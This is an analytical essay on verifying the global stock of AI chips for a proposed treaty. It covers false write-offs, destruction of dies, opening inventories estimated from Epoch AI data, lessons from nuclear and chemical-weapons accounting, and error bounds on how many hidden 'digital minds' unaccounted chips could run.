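But true failure rates differ between sites, and they differed between Titan and Blue Waters even though the hardware was nearly identical. The causes of failure also vary. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that memory errors made up 38.9% of faults in a set of ByteDance clusters, whereas Cui and colleagues found memory on Delta over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the accelerator hardware. If true failure rates varied between sites with a standard deviation of just 0.9 percentage points, σ for the 20,000-chip site would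 be about 180 chips. By the 3.29σ rule, the comparison would reliably detect the operator's false write-offs only once they reached about 600. If every site inflated its failures by the same proportion, the average would rise and no site would stand out.

Comparisons within a site should work better, because real failures follow patterns. On Titan, cards near the top of a rack were hotter and failed sooner. At the height of the problem, Nvidia's model could predict with over 90% accuracy which cards would fail. Cards that failed also tended to log repeated memory errors beforehand. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that some failures at Meta's research clusters came from "lemon nodes", servers with a persistent problem such as ageing or a hardware defect.

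A chip that reportedly failed in a cool rack with a clean error log would deserve a closer look. An operator who knew this could fake the log, though it would be harder to fake one that matched the temperature records and job history.

#### Examining the remains

The inspector can also test a sample of the chips reported dead, as with a factory's rejects. If 10% of them still work, testing 29 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Checking the die numbers as well would expose an operator who had substituted other scrap for the working chips.

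Finding a working chip among those written off doesn't prove that anyone lied, because Cray removed many good processors by mistake. Inspectors would also have to examine about 85,000 of the 500,000 written-off chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 are missing.

### Article V(7) and destruction certificates

Under Article V(7) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the diagnosis would matter little, because broken, surplus and retired chips would all stay in the inventory until their certified destruction, as would a factory's defective ones. Destruction would require oversight and a method approved by the coalition's technical body. Owners could salvage or resell components only with that body's express permission. The draft leaves the details, including the approved methods, to a future annex.

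Under this rule, a chip reported as dead stays in the accounts, so an owner gains nothing by reporting a working chip as dead. The rule also covers failed chips that a workshop might repair.

But it would slow ordinary maintenance. The draft's 14-day notice period for transfers would apply to broken chips too, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer. Patel estimates that an operator installing 100,000 Blackwells would have to pull about 15,000 of them. Any that needed to go back to Nvidia would wait at least two weeks. The technical body could reasonably give standing approval for shipments to a few inspected repair depots. It could also permit salvage at those depots, provided they entered each recovered memory stack in the accounts as a new item.

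The scheme has a gap in its coverage of small owners. The draft requires registers only for clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, so if a firm with ten chips scrapped them or sold them to a repairer, nobody would be expecting a certificate.

#### Chemical weapons and nuclear waste

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for inspecting declared sites. Under it, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The convention's rules for destroying the weapons themselves are closer to what would be needed for chips. They require an essentially irreversible process, forbid dumping in water, burial on land and burning in open pits, and have inspectors monitor the destruction on site. By July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000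 tonnes.

Syria's declared stockpile was part of that total. The organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, after the declared stock had been destroyed. Witnessing the destruction had worked as intended, but it could cover only the stock Syria had declared.

Nuclear rules focus on whether anyone could recover the material. The IAEA ends safeguards on waste only when the nuclear material is used up, too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or "practicably irrecoverable". If an operator stores waste that nobody can currently process, the material moves to a category called retained waste and remains under safeguards.

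By that standard, an accelerator with a burnt-out power regulator is retained waste. A workshop might restore it for $1,400 to $2,800, a small fraction of the price of an H100. Whether a broken chip is recoverable also depends on the market, since a shortage makes harder repairs worthwhile.

### Destroying a die

An inspector needs to see the silicon itself destroyed. Sawing through the board or breaking off its connectors is not enough, because a workshop could move the package to another board. Applying too high a voltage may burn out the chip, but this is hard to verify from outside, because a chip that doesn't respond may only have a broken connection.

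Shredding is easier to check if the pieces are small enough. A B200 die is nearly 3 cm across, but an HBM stack is about 1 cm, so a coarse shredder could let some of the memory through intact. Finer machines already exist for destroying secret data. The US National Security Agency requires them to reduce solid-state drives to particles of 2 mm or less, which would turn one B200 die into at least 200 fragments.

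Accelerators have to be identified before they are shredded, because shredding turns countable items into bulk material. The silicon in a B200 die weighs about 1.5 g. An inspector weighing a bin of mixed metal, plastic and silicon would be very unlikely to notice that one die in a hundred was missing.

The inspector could first read each die's number through the test pins and compare it with the register. If a chip is too damaged to respond, the inspector can read the barcode on the package and X-ray the package to confirm that it contains the right number of dies and memory stacks. An X-ray can't show whether these are the originals, so a laboratory should open a random sample and read the fuses under a microscope. The rest would stay in a sealed container until the inspector watched them enter the shredder, and their entries in the register should be closed only after that.

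The workload looks manageable. At two minutes per chip, identifying 500,000 chips a year would take about 17,000 hours and require roughly ten full-time inspectors, not counting travel, laboratory work and time at the shredder. Owners could reduce the travel by storing dead chips under seal and destroying them in batches.

Fires, floods and lost shipments may leave no chips to shred. Nuclear operators report accidental losses in a separate category. A chip register should do the same and keep the serial numbers on a list of missing chips indefinitely. Otherwise, someone could remove any number of chips from a warehouse and later claim that a fire destroyed them.

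## Chips made before any register existed

A register can list a chip as missing for decades, but only if someone has entered its serial number. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and no authority had a list of them. If a regulator overlooked 1% of that stock when setting up a register, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be outside the accounts from the start, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) could still be zero every year because those chips were never entered.

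An opening inventory can be wrong even if nobody has hidden anything, because owners have been reselling, storing and scrapping chips for years without having to tell anyone. To check it, a regulator needs to compare what owners declare with an independent figure for how many chips exist.

### Working backwards from revenue

Nvidia does not regularly publish the number of chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate it for each generation of chip:

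chips = computing revenue × hardware share × generation's share of sales ÷ average price

Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Hardware probably made up 95% to 99% of this, with software and cloud services making up the rest. Nvidia's comments to investors suggest that the H100 and H200, which belong to a generation called Hopper, accounted for about 80% of sales. Press and analyst reports put their average price in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000, with a middle value of about $28,200. Then

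$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

This estimate is close to the 2.7 million that Epoch AI's full model gives for calendar year 2024. It depends most on the assumed price, and would be 3.2 million at $25,000 a chip or 2.5 million at $32,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these estimates when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, not counting China.

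| Shipped through October 2025, in millions | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 | 4 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 | 3 |
| Both | 6.84 | 7 |

The totals differ by only 2% because the model's errors partly offset each other. But a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so in H100-equivalents the model is about 850,000 short, or 7%. Rounding probably doesn't explain the Blackwell gap, because Huang counted 6 million dies, two to a chip, and the model's figure works out to only about 5 million.

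The Hopper comparison is also less independent than it looks. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, but Epoch AI estimated about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, so the model uses a higher price. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) entry on its sales data reports that in January 2026 the researchers found their code had been using higher prices than they intended. Fixing the mistake would have pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions and the count barely changed. This is a sensible way to get the best estimate, but because Nvidia's figure helped set the price, it can't also confirm the count. Blackwell is the better test, and the model's count for it was about 15% low.

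Estimates for other companies are based on weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips by dividing what Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip, calculated from production costs and a likely profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. In January 2026, it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36% but its estimate of their number by only 5%, because it now assumed a faster switch to newer models.

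In January, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that there were more than 2 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In March, it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of figures from Amazon.

### About 20 million H100-equivalents, give or take

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total in January 2026, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the stock at about 16 million at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of December. Most of the increase over the first total therefore came from new sales in one quarter.

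According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the total grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. A regulator that took its opening inventory then, instead of at the start of the year, would have to account for more than twice as much capacity.

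The width of the error ranges depends on the chip. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 791,000 Hopper chips, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. For a Google chip launched that quarter, the estimate was 40,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000. Independent errors partly cancel when analysts add up many chips and quarters. An error in the assumed price of an H100 does not cancel, because it biases every estimate that uses that price in the same direction, as a miscalibrated scale biases a plutonium plant's measurements all year.

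#### The April correction

On 15 April 2026, nine days after launching its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from them, or 5% of the total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", the category for owners not listed separately, so the total included them twice. The correction brought the ownership total into line with the separate sales total, which did not have this error.

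Comparing the two datasets would have revealed this error, much as comparing a shipper's and a receiver's records does. A confidence interval would not have, because it covers uncertainty in prices and market shares, not spreadsheet mistakes. The error was also in an especially unhelpful place, because "Other" is the category that would include any chips with an unknown owner. One million H100-equivalents would fill 62,500 clusters of 16.

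I would not conclude that public estimates are useless.

Public estimates are precise enough to show whether the stock is nearer 20 million or 30 million H100-equivalents, but not whether a million are missing. The researchers publish their code and log their corrections, so outsiders can find mistakes.

### Who has the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the stock from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

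A regulator could therefore record about 14 million H100-equivalents by dealing with only the five largest owners. Recording the other 6 million or so would take far more work.

Outsiders could not check even the large declarations very closely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data divides up Nvidia's sales by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that half between companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against their capital spending. For Google's own chips, the 90% interval is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If Google declared 3.8 million, nobody could tell from these figures whether it had left out 300,000.

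Many chips would also be outside data centres on the day the accounts opened. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, depending on whether installation takes one quarter or two. The other 4 to 8 million would have been with server makers, in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Inspectors who visited only working data centres could miss a fifth or more of the stock.

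The estimates leave out some chips. Epoch AI starts counting Nvidia's chips in 2022, Google's in 2023 and most others in 2024, and does not subtract retired chips. It also counts sales of Nvidia's L40, a weaker data-centre chip, as zero, although one analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the figures also exclude stock that Nvidia and other designers have not yet sold. These omissions matter little for tracking the industry's growth, but an opening inventory would have to include any of these chips that still worked.

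### What the makers' records would add

Manufacturers have invoices for their sales, so they don't have to estimate them from revenue. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a channel that left a record.

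These records would replace an estimate with a list of individual chips. Suppose they showed 12 million chips, of which owners declared 11.4 million. The remaining 600,000 would include dead chips, unreported resales and smuggled hardware. Each would have a serial number and a first buyer, so investigators would know whom to ask. With public estimates alone, a 5% gap could be due to a wrong assumption about chip prices.

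However, the first buyer is often a server maker or distributor, and a sales record can name a false customer, as TSMC's did for the dies that reached Huawei. Rival governments would also have to trust each other's companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check only samples of the sales data. Sampling would protect commercial secrets but could easily miss a small omission. If manufacturers published cryptographic commitments to their records now, as Cankaya proposes for TSMC, nobody could change the records undetected once treaty negotiations began.

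### The MIRI draft's timetable

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". Countries would have to update it at least every 90 days.

An appendix describes how governments could find the clusters, starting with the largest:

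| Time after the agreement takes effect | Clusters under monitoring, in H100-equivalents | Main ways to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | above 10,000 | Satellite images, electricity use, mandatory reports |
| Day 10 | above 1,000 | Sales records, interviews with data-centre builders and technicians |
| Day 100 | above 100 | Sales records, inspections, checks on start-ups and research groups |
| Year 2 | above 16 | Payments for handing over chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

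Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all the clusters, but the appendix allows two years to find those between 16 and 100. The appendix seems more realistic, in which case the first registers would be incomplete even if every government acted in good faith.

The first deadline is achievable because large data centres are hard to hide. The processors in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and the whole site draws perhaps twice that. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have located most clusters above 1,000 before the agreement begins. Sixteen H100s, however, draw about 11 kilowatts, or roughly 22 with cooling and other equipment, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

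#### Why sixteen

The threshold of 16 is based on the time needed to train an AI system. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft bans training. The limit also spares hobbyists, few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of chips. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, but that the limit might still have to fall to eight. This reasoning does not cover running a finished system, so a law on digital minds would need its own threshold.

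The draft limits memory as well as speed. It covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them would be over the limit. The memory limit partly corrects for the H100-equivalent's weakness as a measure of what a chip can run.

The draft asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers unregistered chips into a larger cluster, because Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain once the clusters are registered.

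#### Testing the cluster sizes

That expectation depends on how chips are distributed between large and small clusters. The draft assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters larger than x chips is proportional to x^(−α). A higher α means that small clusters hold more of the chips. If clusters range from one chip to L chips, the share of all chips in clusters of c or fewer is

share = (c^(1−α) − 1) ÷ (L^(1−α) − 1)

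The table applies this to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents whose largest cluster has 200,000. The values of α are illustrative, not the draft's own fit.

| α | In clusters of 16 or fewer | In clusters of 100 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130,000 (0.7%) | 400,000 (2%) |
| 0.7 | 680,000 (3.4%) | 1.6 million (8%) |
| 0.9 | 2.7 million (13%) | 4.9 million (24%) |

The last row is implausible, because clusters of 100 or fewer chips would have to contain most of the chips that the five largest companies don't own. The first two rows are harder to choose between. In both, more than 80% of chips are in clusters of more than 1,000, so the draft is probably right that governments could register most of the stock within days. But the two rows differ by more than half a million in the number of chips below the threshold.

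The data behind the draft's fit can't settle this. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled public information on about 500 systems and estimates that these represent 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. It included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cut-off was about 2,000 H100s. The draft therefore extends a curve fitted to large, publicly known systems down to clusters about a hundredth of that size, where it has almost no data. A survey of universities, small companies and second-hand dealers would provide better evidence.

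Owners would change their behaviour once they knew a register was coming. Scher and colleagues concede that a staged approach gives governments more time to hide chips. Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to China in the month before American controls took effect, which shows how quickly a market can respond to a deadline. The sales records would need to cover the months before and after the announcement.

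### South Africa's enriched uranium

Nuclear inspectors have had to reconstruct an opening inventory several times. South Africa, for example, secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, but did not publicly admit to the weapons until March 1993. The six weapons had contained about 330 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly 55 kg each.

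Inspectors had to work out whether a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, which operated from the late 1970s to 1990, could have produced more enriched uranium than South Africa declared. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small amount of product, rich in uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted waste. The uranium-235 in the product and waste should add up to the amount that went in, but at first the totals did not match.

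A small error in measuring the waste can cause a large discrepancy. If a plant leaves 400 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in its average uranium-235 content puts the uranium-235 estimate off by 40 kg. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235.

South Africa gave inspectors the plant's old operating records, access to former staff, and permission to visit any site within reason. The records helped to show how much the plant could have produced, given its long periods out of service. In September 1993, the IAEA concluded that the declared quantity was consistent with the plant's history and found no sign of missing material. The arithmetic above suggests that the IAEA could not have excluded an error of a few tens of kilograms. Its conclusion was convincing because the records, the uranium and the people who had made it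 all supported the same account, and because the government had little to gain by keeping a few kilograms.

### America's own plutonium

In 1996, the US Department of Energy published a plutonium balance covering half a century. The United States was well placed to reconstruct this history, since it was checking its own plants and had no inspectors to deceive.

| Plutonium to September 1994 | Tonnes |
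|---|---|
| Produced or otherwise acquired | 111.4 |
| Used in nuclear tests and in war | 3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 |
| Lost to fission and decay, or transferred to others | 2.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 |
| Still in stock | 99.5 |

The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. "Inventory difference" is the American term for MUF. The difference was 2.8 tonnes, which is 2.5% of everything acquired, or 350 significant quantities. Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, accounted for about 1.2 tonnes of it.

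The department blamed causes much like those at Tokai, including plutonium stuck in equipment, poor measurements of waste, and early estimates of how much the reactors had produced. A later balance, to 2009, put the difference at 2.4 tonnes. The difference probably fell partly because dismantling old plants let workers measure material that had been out of reach. There is no good evidence that anyone stole a large part of the rest, but the accounts can't rule it out, and even full cooperation can't recover measurements that nobody made in 1950.

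Chips should be easier to account for, because factories counted them when they were new, but what happened to them afterwards is less certain. If the fate of 2.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equally unclear, that would be 500,000 H100-equivalents.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also tried to establish what Iraq had originally possessed by comparing Iraq's declarations with suppliers' records, captured documents and physical remains.

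The method worked best on missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scuds, and UNSCOM accounted for all but two. The missiles were large and numbered, and the seller had kept records, which makes them the closest parallel to an AI accelerator with a serial number.

A material balance also helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq had imported roughly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and said it was for hospitals. Hospitals needed very little, and by early 1995 inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July, after years of denial, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Because this discrepancy had been evidence of a hidden programme, inspectors and governments probably became more suspicious of the gaps that remained.

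Many of those gaps went back to the summer of 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons without inspectors present. To conceal how much it had, it kept few usable records of what it destroyed. Iraq later said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it, but it could not prove either claim. UNSCOM calculated that Iraq could have made about three times as much.

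An air force document revealed another gap. Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the head of the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, warned in February 2003 against concluding that the missing agent existed, though it was also impossible to rule out. The American and British governments treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded the following month.

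Early in 2003, excavation at a site where Iraq said it had destroyed biological bombs uncovered eight complete bombs and many fragments. At best, these remains could show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, but not how many it had made, which is the number needed for an opening inventory.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group could search sites, read government files and question detained scientists. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. American troops did find about 5,000 old chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, many of them corroded, but these were nothing like the active arsenal that the gaps had seemed to imply.

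Chip owners are now creating the same kind of gap by scrapping accelerators without recording their serial numbers. When a register opens, those chips will look exactly like hidden ones. A regulator could keep the cases of unresolved serial numbers open and accept whatever evidence survives, such as warranty returns and recyclers' invoices. Treating every unresolved number as a working chip would mean accusing many honest owners, and writing them all off would give dishonest owners an easy excuse. Scher and colleagues also propose paying people to hand over chips, including broken ones, which should bring in some that nobody could trace from records. Large owners could reduce the problem without waiting for a treaty if they started recording each chip's serial number and keeping proof of its destruction now.

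## How many hidden minds the remaining uncertainty allows

Better records would reduce the uncertainty about old chips, but chips can also disappear at every later stage. A regulator who wants to limit unlicensed digital minds therefore needs an error budget, which combines all these possibilities into the largest hidden stock consistent with the evidence. Dividing that stock's computing capacity by the computation one mind needs gives the number of minds it could run.

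### Adding up the errors

For each way that chips could be hidden, the regulator makes a best guess of the number hidden and sets an allowance for how much higher the true number could plausibly be. It adds the best guesses together. It combines independent allowances as the square root of the sum of their squares, like measurement errors at a plutonium plant. Errors with a common cause tend to be large at the same time, so it adds their allowances directly.

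Undeclared production and understated yield probably go together, because the same factory or government could be behind both. A single dishonest owner could likewise falsify transfers, invent write-offs and set out dummies for the inspectors. Then

bound = best guesses + √(A² + B² + C²)

where A is the allowance for the opening inventory, B is the sum for production and yield, and C is the sum for transfers, write-offs and missed inspections.

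Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024 and gives an upper limit for each quarter. The year's total could be too low by about 234,000 (9%) if the four quarterly errors are independent, or by 464,000 (17%) if they move together. The larger figure is safer because the estimate uses the same price assumption for the whole year. It is also close to the 18% by which Nvidia's Blackwell shipments exceeded the model's estimate.

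#### Illustration 1: public data only

Suppose that at the end of 2025 owners declared 20 million H100-equivalents, matching the public sales estimate, and nobody inspected them. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. All figures in the table are in H100-equivalents.

| Source of error | Assumption | Best guess | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
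| Opening inventory | True total up to 17% higher | 0 | 3,400,000 |
| Undeclared production | Up to 1% of 2025 output | 0 | 130,000 |
| Yield | Factories with a tenth of output report 55% instead of 60% | 0 | 120,000 |
| Transfers | Epoch AI's median and upper limit for smuggling | 660,000 | 940,000 |
| False write-offs | Owners have scrapped 5% of the stock; 10% of that works, or at most 30% | 100,000 | 200,000 |
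| Missed inspections | Up to 1% of other declared chips are absent | 0 | 200,000 |

The transfers row assumes that the last legitimate holders still declare the smuggled chips, as Company-1 allegedly did. Otherwise, the opening inventory would already include those chips.

Allowances A, B and C are 3.4 million, 250,000 and 1.34 million H100-equivalents, which combine in quadrature to about 3.7 million. Adding the best guesses brings the bound to 4.4 million, or 22% of the stock. Summing the allowances directly instead would raise the bound to about 5.8 million.

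The opening inventory is by far the largest term. The assumptions about production, yield, write-offs and inspections are close to guesses, but doubling all four would raise the bound only to about 4.7 million. If the stock has grown to 52 million by the end of 2026 and the proportions are unchanged, the bound is about 11.5 million.

#### Illustration 2: a full register with inspections

Suppose a register opened at the end of 2025 with the same 20 million chips, and factories made another 32 million in its first year. For simplicity, every chip has one die and is equivalent to one H100.

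Random checks limit several of the errors. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If n random checks all come back clean, they suggest with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the items are bad. For 3,000 clean checks, that limit is about one in 1,000.

| Source of error | Assumption | Best guess | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 1% of the original serial numbers are unresolved; half of those chips work, or at most all | 100,000 | 100,000 |
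| Undeclared production | Up to 0.1% of the year's output | 0 | 32,000 |
| Yield | Inspectors retest 10,000 of 21 million rejected dies and none works | 0 | 6,400 |
| Transfers | 96 million movements, one in 1,000 misrecorded, 5% of those never explained | 0 | 4,800 |
| False write-offs | Inspectors retest 3,000 of 1.8 million dead chips and none works | 0 | 1,800 |
| Missed inspections | Inspectors test 60,000 of 52 million chips and all work | 0 | 2,600 |

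The bound is about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the stock. That is less than a fiftieth of the bound from public data for a stock of the same size.

The opening inventory is again the largest term, so more inspections would lower the bound only slightly. Even if the last three allowances were zero, the bound would fall by less than 1,000. If investigators instead resolved nine-tenths of the missing serial numbers, the bound would fall to about 51,000, and undeclared production would become the largest term. The allowance for undeclared production is also the hardest to justify, because inspectors can't take a random sample of factories they don't know about.

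The last row assumes that no dummy can pass the test.

### How the hidden stock changes

If nobody hides any more chips, the hidden stock shrinks as chips fail:

H(t) = H₀e^(−λt)

H₀ is the initial hidden stock, t is time in years and λ is the rate at which chips go out of use. If that rate is constant, λ is one divided by the average lifespan. Epoch AI assumes a typical AI chip lasts between three and six years, which implies a λ of 0.33 to 0.17. A hidden stock of 210,000 would then fall to between 40,000 and 91,000 after five years.

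That is probably too optimistic, because someone running forbidden minds may be unable to buy newer chips and so keep the old ones until they fail. If only permanent failures matter, about 164,000 chips would remain after five years if 5% fail each year, and 200,000 if 1% do. The failure rate isn't constant, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the decline.

The number of minds could rise even as chips fail. If better software cut the computation needed to run a mind to a third of its previous level each year, a stock that lost a third of its chips annually could run twice as many minds as the year before.

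Continued diversion changes the picture much more. If a constant share s of production disappears, and production starts at P₀ and grows at a rate g, then

H(t) = H₀e^(−λt) + sP₀(e^(gt) − e^(−λt)) ÷ (g + λ)

Sales of computing capacity have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, which makes g about 0.92. In the second illustration, output would reach a rate of about 49 million H100-equivalents a year by the end of the first year. The table starts at that point, with a hidden stock of 210,000 and a failure rate of 5% a year.

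| Years later | No new diversion | 0.1% of constant output | 0.1% of output growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 250,000 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 180,000 | 320,000 | 930,000 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 380,000 | 5.1 million |

In the last column, the hidden share of the world's stock falls from 0.4% to about 0.1%, while the number of hidden chips rises 24-fold. A regulator who reported only percentages would seem to be doing better every year. For the number of hidden minds to stay under a fixed limit, the share of chips that escape would have to fall about as fast as production grew.

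The five-year figure is more an extrapolation than a forecast, because it requires annual output to grow almost a hundredfold. Epoch AI notes that growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. It also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### How much computation a mind needs

The basic conversion from hardware to minds is

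N = capacity × utilisation ÷ computation per mind

Capacity and computation per mind are both measured in operations per second. Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that the software achieves, and real systems never reach 100%.

The human brain is the usual reference point for the computation a mind needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computation. He relied most on the mechanistic method, which counts signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal perhaps once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

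A second method takes the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this less weight, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. Another method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. The last uses how fast information moves around the brain, but Carlsmith did not examine it in depth.

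Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

The table applies his range to three hidden stocks at full utilisation. It counts each H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second, the H100's 16-bit speed. If 8-bit precision were enough, the numbers of minds would double. At 40% utilisation, they would fall by 60%.

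| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Minds at 10¹³ | Minds at 10¹⁵ | Minds at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million (public data, end of 2025) | 440 million | 4.4 million | 44,000 |
| 660,000 (median smuggling estimate) | 65 million | 650,000 | 6,500 |
| 210,000 (full register) | 21 million | 210,000 | 2,100 |

At the central estimate of the brain's computation, one H100 runs about one mind. The uncertainty in that estimate spans a factor of 10,000, far more than the factor of about 20 between the largest and smallest hidden stocks. Better accounting would still help, because halving the hidden stock halves the number of minds it could run, however much computation a mind needs.

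#### Objections to the estimate

Carlsmith is not a neuroscientist, and he says neuroscientists have no consensus. Some of the experts he consulted doubted that the mechanistic range was high enough, and he warns that the people who agreed to talk may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave higher estimates in their 2008 roadmap for emulating brains. They put a model of every neuron's signals at about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a model that also includes the detailed electrical behaviour inside each neuron at about 10²². With 660,000 H100-equivalents, someone could run about 650 minds of the first kind, or one of the second kind at about a fifteenth of normal speed.

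The estimates also answer slightly different questions. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. A program could do that without being conscious, and a faithful copy of a particular person might need much more detail. An artificial mind might also need fewer than 10¹³ operations a second, because evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think. A regulator setting a cautious limit would therefore have to consider the low end of the range, where even the full register allows for 21 million hidden minds.

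#### Memory

A computer also has to store a mind and move its data quickly enough. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 125,000 of them to hold those 10,000 terabytes. A hidden stock of 660,000 H100s could then hold only five such minds in memory, although it has enough computing power for 650,000 at the central estimate. If one byte were enough for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a mind would take up 100 terabytes and the stock could hold about 530. Memory could therefore be a much tighter limit than computing power for emulated brains, unless they can be compressed.

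Later chips don't improve the ratio by much. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, but it counts as about 2.5 H100s, so it has slightly less per H100-equivalent than an H100 does.

### Present AI systems

Nobody knows whether today's AI systems are minds in any morally important sense, but measurements of how many of them a chip can run are much better than the equivalent measurements for brains. A chip usually serves many users of a model in one batch. It reads part of the model's weights from memory, applies it to every user's session, then reads the next part. All the sessions share one copy of the weights, so each needs extra memory only for a record of its own text.

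SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token (a word or part of one). Each token takes about 98 billion operations, two for each weight in use. An agent producing 60 tokens a second would therefore need about 6 trillion operations a second, and one H200 could run nearly 170 such agents if arithmetic were the only limit.

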